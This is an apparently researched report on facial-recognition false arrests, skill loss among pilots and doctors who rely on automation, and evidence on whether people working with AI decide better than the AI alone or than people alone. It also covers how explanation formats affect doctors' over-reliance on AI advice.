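### The police case for face searches

Police and ministers value facial recognition because it can give police a name when they have only a picture. Wilding quotes the head of London's Metropolitan Police calling it a "game-changing tool", and a British minister who considers it the biggest breakthrough in catching criminals since DNA matching.

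The false-match calculation partly supports them. A search that narrows 10 million people to 11 is very useful, even though 10 of the 11 are innocent, because detectives can discreetly check the whereabouts of 11 people but not of 10 million. On this view, a match is like an anonymous tip, which can help police solve a case but can also ruin a life if they believe it without investigating.

Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, agrees in principle that a face match is not legal grounds for an arrest. He told reporters that he would probably "kick" an officer out of his office for presenting it that way, Biometric Update reports. The arrests of Dillon and Richardson show that agreeing on the principle is not enough, because both investigations had a witness as well as a match, so officers could believe they were following the rule.

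The argument for treating matches as leads also depends on police having time to investigate them properly. British police now make more than 25,000 searches a month on the national database. If each search produced 10 candidates and detectives spent an hour on each candidate, the checks would take 250,000 hours a month. Forces could investigate only the highest-ranked candidates, but South Wales Police arrested a man who was 32nd on a list, and later paid him damages.

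Supporters of a complete ban on police use of facial recognition, including Green, would not be satisfied by better checking. More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use, although Virginia and New Orleans later reversed their bans.

### What nobody has counted

By July 2026, the ACLU had counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false face matches. Osorio's case is not among them, so the true number is higher. Cases can also take years to emerge. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026.

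Many people may never learn that software led police to them. Lazzaro reports that most American police departments do not have to disclose their face searches, few keep records of them, and prosecutors often do not have to tell defendants about them. Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 over a $50 drug sale, said he had been falsely matched but could not get enough information about the search to challenge the match.

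Nobody can calculate an error rate from the known mistakes without knowing how many searches police have run. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be one in 1,000 if police had made 15,000 searches, and one in 100,000 if they had made 1.5 million. Even a count of searches would not show how well people check the results. If detectives had ruled out 985 of 1,000 innocent candidates and arrested the other 15, the public would hear only about the 15 arrests. The known cases show that human checks can fail at every stage, but they can't be used to estimate how often those checks succeed.

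To find out, police would need to record several things for every search:

- the quality of the picture and the threshold
- how many candidates the software returned, and whom officers investigated
- what independent evidence they found before any line-up or arrest
- whether the case ended in a conviction, an acquittal or dropped charges, and whether later evidence cleared anyone

A conviction does not prove that a face match was right. Researchers could test the human checks more directly with old cases in which DNA had established who was guilty. They could remove the culprit's photograph from a copy of the database, run the search again and give the results to detectives who did not know the case. Every candidate would be innocent, and the researchers could count how many the detectives wanted to arrest.

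## Whether regular use of AI weakens unaided skill

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how automation in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits could leave people unprepared to take over from it. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave operators the rest, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Handling failures is the hardest part of the job, but operators now have to do it without the daily practice that routine control used to provide.

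Bainbridge gives the example of changing a setting in an industrial process. An experienced operator makes a few adjustments and the process settles at its new level, while a beginner overshoots and the process swings around the target. An experienced operator who has only monitored an automated process for a long time may have become a beginner again, and may not know whether the swings come from a fault in the process or from their own corrections. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

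The argument covers several different problems:

- **Losing a skill.** An experienced person gets worse at a task through lack of practice. This is deskilling.
- **Never acquiring it.** Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned by controlling the process themselves, as later generations would not. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* calls the same problem among trainee doctors "never-skilling".
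- **Losing track of the current situation.** Operators who controlled a plant manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly may have all the necessary skill but not know what is going on.

### What airline pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and switched off parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying time. They could still read the instruments and steer by hand reasonably well, but had more trouble with the thinking that computers normally do for them. All 16 had learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it. Only one completed this part of the test without a significant mistake, and seven misjudged the point at which to abandon a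 landing.

The researchers also made every airspeed reading false by blocking the sensors, much as ice did on Air France Flight 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and eight pilots set it off at least four times.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more frequently tended to make more navigation errors (r = 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. But inattentive pilots may be worse navigators anyway, and the study has no scores from before the pilots used automation, so it cannot show how much skill they lost.

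Steering skill can weaken too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. Casner and colleagues counted only larger deviations, such as being more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, so they could have missed this kind of decline.

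### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021 and then, as part of a randomised trial, used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after, leaving out each clinic's first 100 procedures with the software in place.

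The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Together they did 1,443 procedures without AI:

| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived (795) | After AI arrived (648) |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one adenoma or cancer | 28.4% (226) | 22.4% (145) |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
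| Colonoscopies that found cancer | 6 | 8 |

The first row shows the adenoma detection rate, a standard measure of a doctor's performance. It fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. When the AI was on, the rate was 25.3% (186 of 734), so the doctors did no better with its help than they had before they started using it.

In a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, Omer Ahmad of University College London called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Sánchez's 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

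### What else could explain the fall

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the fall, because other things changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for bowel cancer, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas.

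Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall in adenoma detection remained. A change in age alone could not have caused it. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to lower the overall rate by 6 points (6 ÷ 20.8 = 0.29). The median age fell only from 62 to 59. But the researchers could not adjust for factors missing from the records. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients, and there were no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel.

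Chance may also have exaggerated the fall at the best clinics. The clinic with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop, 12.1 points. A clinic that does unusually well in autumn will tend to do worse in winter with or without AI, an effect called regression to the mean. In UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, Shazia Siddique of the University of Pennsylvania interprets the same pattern as a sign that top performers are at the greatest risk of deskilling, and the data fit both explanations.

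*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that genuine skill loss is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in the other measures. However, the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy also fell by about a fifth, which weakens this objection, though that result was less certain statistically. Advanced adenomas are usually larger, so a doctor who searched less carefully would probably miss smaller growths first.

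Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Skills built over decades are unlikely to fade in three months. Perhaps the doctors had got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less carefully even when the software was off. That would be closer to complacency than to deskilling, and it might disappear once they stopped using AI altogether.

Budzyń and colleagues later described their study as a way to generate hypotheses, not to reach definitive conclusions. They were replying to several letters, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) with the same title as the study.

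### AI in half the rooms

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports a more reassuring result from a single centre in Japan. From January 2021 to December 2023, the centre had detection software in half its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The same doctors worked with and without AI. The researchers matched similar patients, leaving 2,356 in each group, and kept a running total to see whether detection drifted above or below the expected rate.

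Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived improved even in procedures without it. Those who started below 25% showed no significant change in procedures without the software. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so ordinary improvement over the three years could have hidden a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial that welcomed the results, also noted that the research team included developers of the software.

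Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, highlight the more worrying result that doctors found invasive cancer in 31 patients without AI but only 16 with it. Doctors also found more of the larger adenomas without AI. Henry and East suggest that the software distracts doctors from dangerous growths by drawing attention to trivial ones.

In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura and colleagues answer that the numbers are small and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching missed. They also think the software would have made little difference to whether doctors saw the cancers, because these averaged about 2 centimetres across. If both groups of patients had the same underlying rate, chance would split 47 cancers at least this unevenly about 4% of the time, which is a good reason to investigate further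 but doesn't prove harm.

The dispute is mainly about what happens while AI is on, but it also affects what the study shows about skill. Okumura's group suggest that doctors may have learned from the software and used that skill in procedures without it. If Henry and East are right, doctors may have done well in those procedures partly because the software was not distracting them.

### Taking the software away

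A newer study from Norway tested what happens when doctors stop using AI altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software. They measured how often doctors found at least one polyp, a growth that may or may not be an adenoma, of 5 millimetres or more:

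| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found polyps more often with AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, they performed about as well after using AI as they had before. The experienced doctors' performance did not change significantly at any stage.

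This is reassuring, but the margin of error allows for a fall of about five percentage points in either group, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the doctors in their own study had stopped. Any deskilling effect might therefore be temporary. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both studies, so they do not come from rival groups.

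*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a much larger set of colonoscopies, more than 334,000, at facilities run by the US Veterans Health Administration. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities that received AI devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not. These figures show the benefit of having AI available, but not how well doctors who are used to it would do without it. An accompanying editorial warns that the devices could become a crutch for trainees and hide gaps in their skills until the devices are removed.

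### Fractions and reading after AI help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first experiment, everyone had 15 fraction problems to solve and could skip any of them without penalty. For the first 12, one group could use a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning, and both groups did the last three unaided. The second experiment used similar problems, and the third used reading comprehension questions.

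| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before giving one group AI. The gap in problems solved was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first experiment, and the difference in skipping could easily have been due to chance.

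How people used the chatbot may also matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems unaided, while those who asked for hints solved 76% and those who never had AI solved 77%. The groups had similar scores beforehand, but people chose how to use the chatbot, so less motivated participants may have been more likely to ask for answers.

The gap probably reflects missed practice and reduced effort, since people do not forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. Participants without AI had just practised on about a dozen problems, while many of those with it had copied the answers. Participants also earned the same however many problems they solved, whereas a doctor who gives up can harm a patient. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they do not know whether the effect lasts.

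The results are more relevant to people who are still learning. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice programmers. Those with access to AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively. They were not significantly more efficient either. The less experienced Norwegian doctors showed no such harm, perhaps because their software only marked possible growths and left them to do the rest of the examination, whereas a chatbot can do the whole task.

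### When a lost skill no longer matters

Calculators may have weakened people's arithmetic, but most people accept the trade-off. In *Reply to Lei et al*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2026) use this comparison to argue that AI could free doctors for more important parts of patient care, though they want to protect life-critical skills such as resuscitation. Van de Sande and colleagues call the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who spends less time scanning each image for growths might spend more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about the growths found. Van de Sande's group thinks this reallocation becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

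If the only drawback of regular AI use were that doctors perform worse without it, patients could still benefit overall. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by 4 percentage points when it is on, roughly as in the veterans' study, and dependence on it lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off, as the Polish study might suggest. Patients as a group would then benefit if doctors had AI for more than 60% of colonoscopies, since at 60% the gain (0.6 × 4) equals the loss (0.4 × 6).

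But misleading output is a harder problem. AI systems sometimes miss cancers and match the wrong faces, so people need to check them more than a calculator, which rarely needs checking. If an organisation relies on a person to catch such errors, that person's unaided skill is part of the safeguard. If overseeing AI wears down the overseer, as Mitchell and colleagues claim, the safeguard could weaken with use.

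People can therefore safely lose a skill if the tool is nearly always available and they don't need the skill to catch its mistakes or to learn something else. Schoolchildren still need to learn fractions, for example, because, as Liu and colleagues note, algebra builds on them. Those who want accurate systems to decide alone can accept more deskilling than those who want a person to check each decision.

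### A trial that could settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for one period with AI and another without it, in random order. But if AI causes a lasting loss of skill, the loss would carry over into a later period without AI and complicate the comparison. A trial could avoid this by keeping two separate groups:

1. Measure every doctor's detection rate without AI for several months.
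2. Randomly assign half the doctors to use AI for a year while the others continue without it.
3. Turn off the AI and measure both groups immediately, then again three months later.
4. Analyse trainees separately, to see whether those who learned with AI reach the same unaided standard as those who learned without it.

Ordinary learning over time and events such as the suspension of Polish screening would affect both groups. A gap between the groups would suggest a temporary habit if it disappeared within three months and lost skill if it remained.

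To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, the trial would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies in each group if the results were independent. It would need more in practice because some doctors consistently find more adenomas than others. If differences between doctors accounted for 2% of the variation and each doctor did 50 unaided colonoscopies, each group would need about 1,600 colonoscopies by 32 doctors. The Polish study had 19 doctors in total and the Norwegian one had 13.

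Asking half the doctors to work without AI would be easier to justify because experts disagree about its benefits. According to Siddique, the American Gastroenterological Association drafted a guideline in favour of AI in colonoscopy, then changed it after public comments to make no recommendation.

Detection rates depend on the patients as well as the doctor, so researchers could also test all the doctors on the same recorded colonoscopies, with growths at known locations. Benefits caseworkers could take a similar test by deciding old cases without AI, provided later evidence had established the right answers.

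## Whether a person with an AI decides better than the AI alone

A doctor or caseworker who has kept every skill may still make an accurate system's decisions worse. Most studies cannot detect this. To test for augmentation, meaning that people decide better with the system than without it, researchers need scores for people alone and for people with the system. To test for synergy, meaning that the pair decides better than either the person or the system alone, they also need a score for the system alone.

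In simulated consultations run by Cusacovich and colleagues, an AI assistant raised family doctors' accuracy to 74.6%. If the assistant's own lists of diagnoses would have scored 70%, this result shows synergy as well as augmentation, but if they would have scored 80%, the doctors using the assistant were less accurate than the assistant alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, observe that people who praise human–AI teams usually have synergy in mind, where the team does better than either the person or the AI alone, since otherwise they would just use the better of the two. Vaccaro et al. consider augmentation, where the team does better than the person alone, a suitable standard when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

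### When overriding helps

Take a yes-or-no decision, where overriding a wrong answer always gives the right one. Suppose the system is right with probability *a*. The person corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *r* of its right answers. Together they are right with probability

*a* + *c*(1 − *a*) − *ra*

The doctor in the mammogram example worked with a system that was 90% accurate, corrected 60% of its errors and spoiled 10% of its right answers. That gives 0.90 + 0.06 − 0.09 = 0.87, or 87%. (The spoiled share is the doctor's under-reliance, and the corrected share is whatever over-reliance leaves.)

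Overriding raises accuracy only if *c*(1 − *a*) is larger than *ra*, which means that

*c*/*r* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the number of right answers the system gives for each wrong one. At 90% accuracy it is nine, so the doctor would have to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. This doctor is only six times as likely. The bar rises steeply as systems improve:

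| System's accuracy | *c*/*r* must exceed | Accuracy with this doctor | Share of right answers this doctor could spoil and break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 81% | 25.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 87% | 6.7% |
| 99% | 99 | 89.7% | 0.6% |

At 99%, even a doctor who caught every error would lower accuracy by overriding more than about 1% of the right answers.

The table is based on the assumption that the doctor behaves the same way whatever the system's accuracy. In practice, someone who knows that a system is nearly always right will probably override it less, introducing fewer errors but also correcting fewer. A better system's remaining errors may also be harder to spot. If there are more than two possible answers, replacing one wrong answer with another gains nothing, so *c* should count only the overrides that reach the right one.

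### The evidence from 420 papers

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. An effect size is a measured difference, such as the gap in test scores between people with and without a chatbot. To compare results for accuracy, speed and quality, the researchers converted every difference to Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation of the scores and corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. On a test with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, a gain of 0.53 would raise the average to 75.3.

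The results resemble those of the 2024 analysis, although the two sets of studies barely overlap:

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 (370 effect sizes) | +0.53 (1,955 effect sizes) |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (370 effect sizes) | −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |

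In both analyses, AI helped people on average (augmentation), but the pair did worse than whichever of them was better alone (negative synergy). The evidence for the 2026 synergy figure is much weaker than for the augmentation figure, because fewer than one in ten of the effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone. The synergy figure's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to −0.18, and leaving out eight unusual experiments of the 54 shrinks the loss to 0.20.

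The loss also doesn't always justify removing the person, since people did better than the AI in about a third of the 2024 comparisons. On average, combinations scored 0.30 higher than the AI alone, though the margin of error just included zero. Where the AI was better alone, adding a person lowered performance by 0.53, but where people were better alone, the combination beat the AI by 2.20. Adding a person therefore tended to hurt in the cases where an organisation would seriously consider automation.

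The baseline is also slightly unfair to the pairs, because the researchers could see afterwards whether the people or the AI had done better, whereas an employer has to choose between them beforehand.

#### How the automated analysis worked

AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did nearly all the work for the 2026 analysis, following a protocol the researchers had registered in advance. The agents screened 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers. They repeat the process as new studies appear, so the totals will change.

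Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage and had a Claude model recheck another 30. The model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks were small, so as many as 10% of all papers could contain errors even if none were found in 30.

The review included only peer-reviewed papers in English, so the newest AI models are probably under-represented. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished. A standard correction found no missing studies, but that does not rule them out. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular hospital or bank.

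### Why the better partner matters

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split in their 2024 results with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and together they scored 69%. At identifying birds in photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. To match an AI that is right 73% of the time, people using it have to be at least 2.7 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, which they were with birds but not with hotel reviews.

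The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. They did not test this, but it would explain why pairs gain most when the AI is worse than its user, and why synergy becomes harder to achieve as AI systems become better than people at the task.

In the 2024 analysis, average synergy rose from −0.56 for studies published in 2020 to +0.11 for those published in 2023. The trend did not continue in the newer studies of generative AI, perhaps because the systems had become harder to improve on.

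### Dividing the work

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. The alternative is to decide beforehand which parts of the work each will do. Only three experiments had tried this:

- Physical therapists gave an AI system feedback on particular features of a patient's case, and the system then made the assessment. It was 93% accurate, compared with 87% without their feedback and 75% for therapists alone.
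- An image classifier estimated how well people would do on each picture and passed on those where it expected them to do better. The pair scored 84%, the classifier alone 75% and people alone 67%.
- People edited summaries written by an AI. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves but above the AI's 4.7.

These experiments showed an average gain of 0.22 over the better partner, but there were so few of them that the true effect could easily have been negative. The 2026 analysis found better results for both augmentation (p = 0.005) and synergy (p = 0.031) when people and AI divided the work. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for new experiments. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. They also found larger gains over people alone when the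 AI explained its output, a result the 2024 analysis had not found.

The override formula shows why dividing the work could help. Suppose a system reads 1,000 scans and gets 990 right. If the doctor from the mammogram example reviews them all, she or he corrects 6 errors but makes 99 right answers wrong, leaving 897 right. Now suppose the system can pick out 40 doubtful scans that include 8 of its 10 errors. It is right on only 80% of those, so the threshold for useful overrides falls from 99 to 4, which this doctor exceeds. Reviewing only those 40, the doctor corrects about 5 errors and makes about 3 right answers wrong, for a total of nearly 992 right. This gain depends on whether the system can tell which scans are doubtful.

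A person and an AI can also share work by having one draft and the other revise, which may suit writing better than decisions. The 2024 analysis found a gain of 0.19 over the better partner in tasks with open-ended answers, though chance could explain it, and a loss of 0.27 in decisions. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 healthcare professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care for medical validity. An estimated 85% of the AI drafts that physicians had revised scored 4 or more, compared with 65% of texts by physicians alone and 53% of those by the AI alone. The combination did better than either alone, but the study was small, used hypothetical cases at one centre, and rated explanations rather than the decisions themselves.

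### Doctors with GPT-4 and later models

Three randomised trials of doctors with language models also scored the model alone.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis.

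In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians used a customised GPT system designed for collaboration. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Some clinicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger model, GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases. The 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France, could list up to three diagnoses. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answers.

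| Trial | Model | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | Customised GPT | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The scores measure different things, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The two later trials found clear augmentation, but the difference in the first could be due to chance. None found synergy. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the gap between the pairs and the AI alone could also be due to chance.

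GPT-4's 92%, the first trial's best-known result, came from a secondary analysis with only three runs of the model. The researchers had also refined their instructions to GPT-4, while the physicians wrote their own. Of the 50 physicians, 29 had never used such tools or used them less than once a month. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not test why physicians failed to benefit. They may have asked poor questions, anchored on their first ideas or dismissed good suggestions.

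In 178 cases in the kidney trial, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Doctors corrected 85 of these answers (48%) and left the other 93 wrong. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a bad suggestion. Under-reliance therefore led to far more wrong answers than over-reliance. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a similar comparison, in which 46 physicians adopted right advice after a wrong first answer 64% of the time.

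These percentages are based on the doctor's first answer, so they are not the *c* and *r* of the override formula, which measure how many of the system's errors and right answers the doctor overrode.

The kidney trial probably overstates the benefit of AI assistance a little, because the doctors without AI had no other resources to consult. The AI group's first answers were also right only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the other group. Perhaps they tried less hard because they knew help was coming, or perhaps the groups differed by chance. Either way, the 20-point gap between the groups is a fairer measure of the benefit than the 32-point rise within the AI group.

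GPT-4 has also helped with treatment decisions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage five patients. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it but took about two minutes longer per case. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that physicians using GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

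*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled the studies available by June 2025 and found that people working with an AI had no consistent advantage over the AI alone. Only ten studies were eligible, two of which measured diagnostic accuracy, so the review could not have settled much.

All of these trials used written cases in which somebody had already chosen the relevant facts, which suits a language model. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,609 studies published up to September 2025. According to Bentegeac and colleagues' summary of the review, models beat people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and did so less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. The AI may therefore be better alone less often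 in clinics than in trials, and that is the condition under which adding a person makes its decisions worse. But most of those studies tested models that are now old. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports that in a Harvard-led study, OpenAI's o1-preview, which is older than GPT-5, matched or surpassed physicians at emergency-room triage and other tasks.

### What an average score leaves out

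Accuracy counts every mistake equally, even if some do more harm than others. Suppose a missed cancer does *w* times as much harm as an unnecessary recall, and the doctor's overrides either catch missed cancers or cause unnecessary recalls. Overriding then reduces harm if *w* × *c*/*r* exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* is the share of its wrong answers that the doctor corrects, and *r* is the share of its right answers that the doctor spoils. If *c* is six times *r*, overriding a 90% accurate system reduces harm when a missed cancer is more than 1.5 times as bad as a recall. With a 99% accurate system, a missed cancer would have to be more than 16.5 times as bad, and many people would accept that it is.

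Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in radiology and bail decisions, a person might be worth keeping to prevent rare but very serious errors, even if the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average. This only works if the person catches those errors. In Yan Chen's mammogram study, readers who saw the AI's output overlooked most of the cancers it had missed, so a hospital cannot assume that its reviewers will stop the worst mistakes.

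An average can also hide errors concentrated in one group. Toma and Yusupov cite research in which AI systems for reading chest X-rays underdiagnosed patients from underserved populations. Suppose a system is right for 873 of 900 patients in the majority and 77 of 100 in the minority. Its overall accuracy is 95%, and the doctor from the mammogram example would lower it. But for the minority the bar is only 3.3, and the same doctor would raise accuracy from 77% to about 83%. A hospital that looked only at the overall figure would remove a check that was helping the minority. The check would help less if the doctor tended to make the same errors as the system, so the hospital should measure *c* and *r* separately for each group.

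Some goals do not appear in the score. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) cites findings that language models recommend more tests and referrals than the treating physicians, at a higher projected cost, and that clinicians write more practical and cost-effective treatment plans than a conversational AI. In the paper's own study, nine primary care physicians often filtered the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them all. A grader who gives points for every appropriate test would reward the model's longer list, even though the patient has to pay for and attend the extra tests.

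Measuring patients' outcomes would capture more of this, but it is harder. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) points out that outcomes such as death rates matter most but have many causes besides the AI, while measures closely tied to the AI's output are less informative about patients' health. A trial comparing the outcomes of patients treated by the AI alone with those of patients treated by a doctor using the AI would also have to let the AI treat some patients without a doctor's approval, which few hospitals would allow before they knew the trial's results.

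## Which changes to screens and working routines reduce over-reliance

Most hospitals and benefits offices will keep a person involved in decisions for now, so they need to know what helps that person reject wrong advice from an AI system. Any change that makes people accept less advice, whether right or wrong, will reduce over-reliance, but it will also make them reject some correct advice. A fair test measures both effects.

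### Explanations

An explanation gives the user something to check. If an AI system flags possible cancer on a mammogram and gives a dense patch as the reason, the doctor can look at that patch and disagree. But explanations can also make a system seem more reliable than it is. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found no sign that explanations helped people catch errors, and *Who Does What?* cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers.

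Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit. They found situations in which explanations reduced over-reliance. If so, an explanation should help when it makes checking easier. For example, a caseworker can quickly confirm that a payslip is missing, but working through several dozen weighted indicators could take longer than reading the file.

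The format matters too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats:

| | Single diagnosis, little or no explanation | Ranked list of five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
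| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. The last row gives ranges because the results depended on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct.

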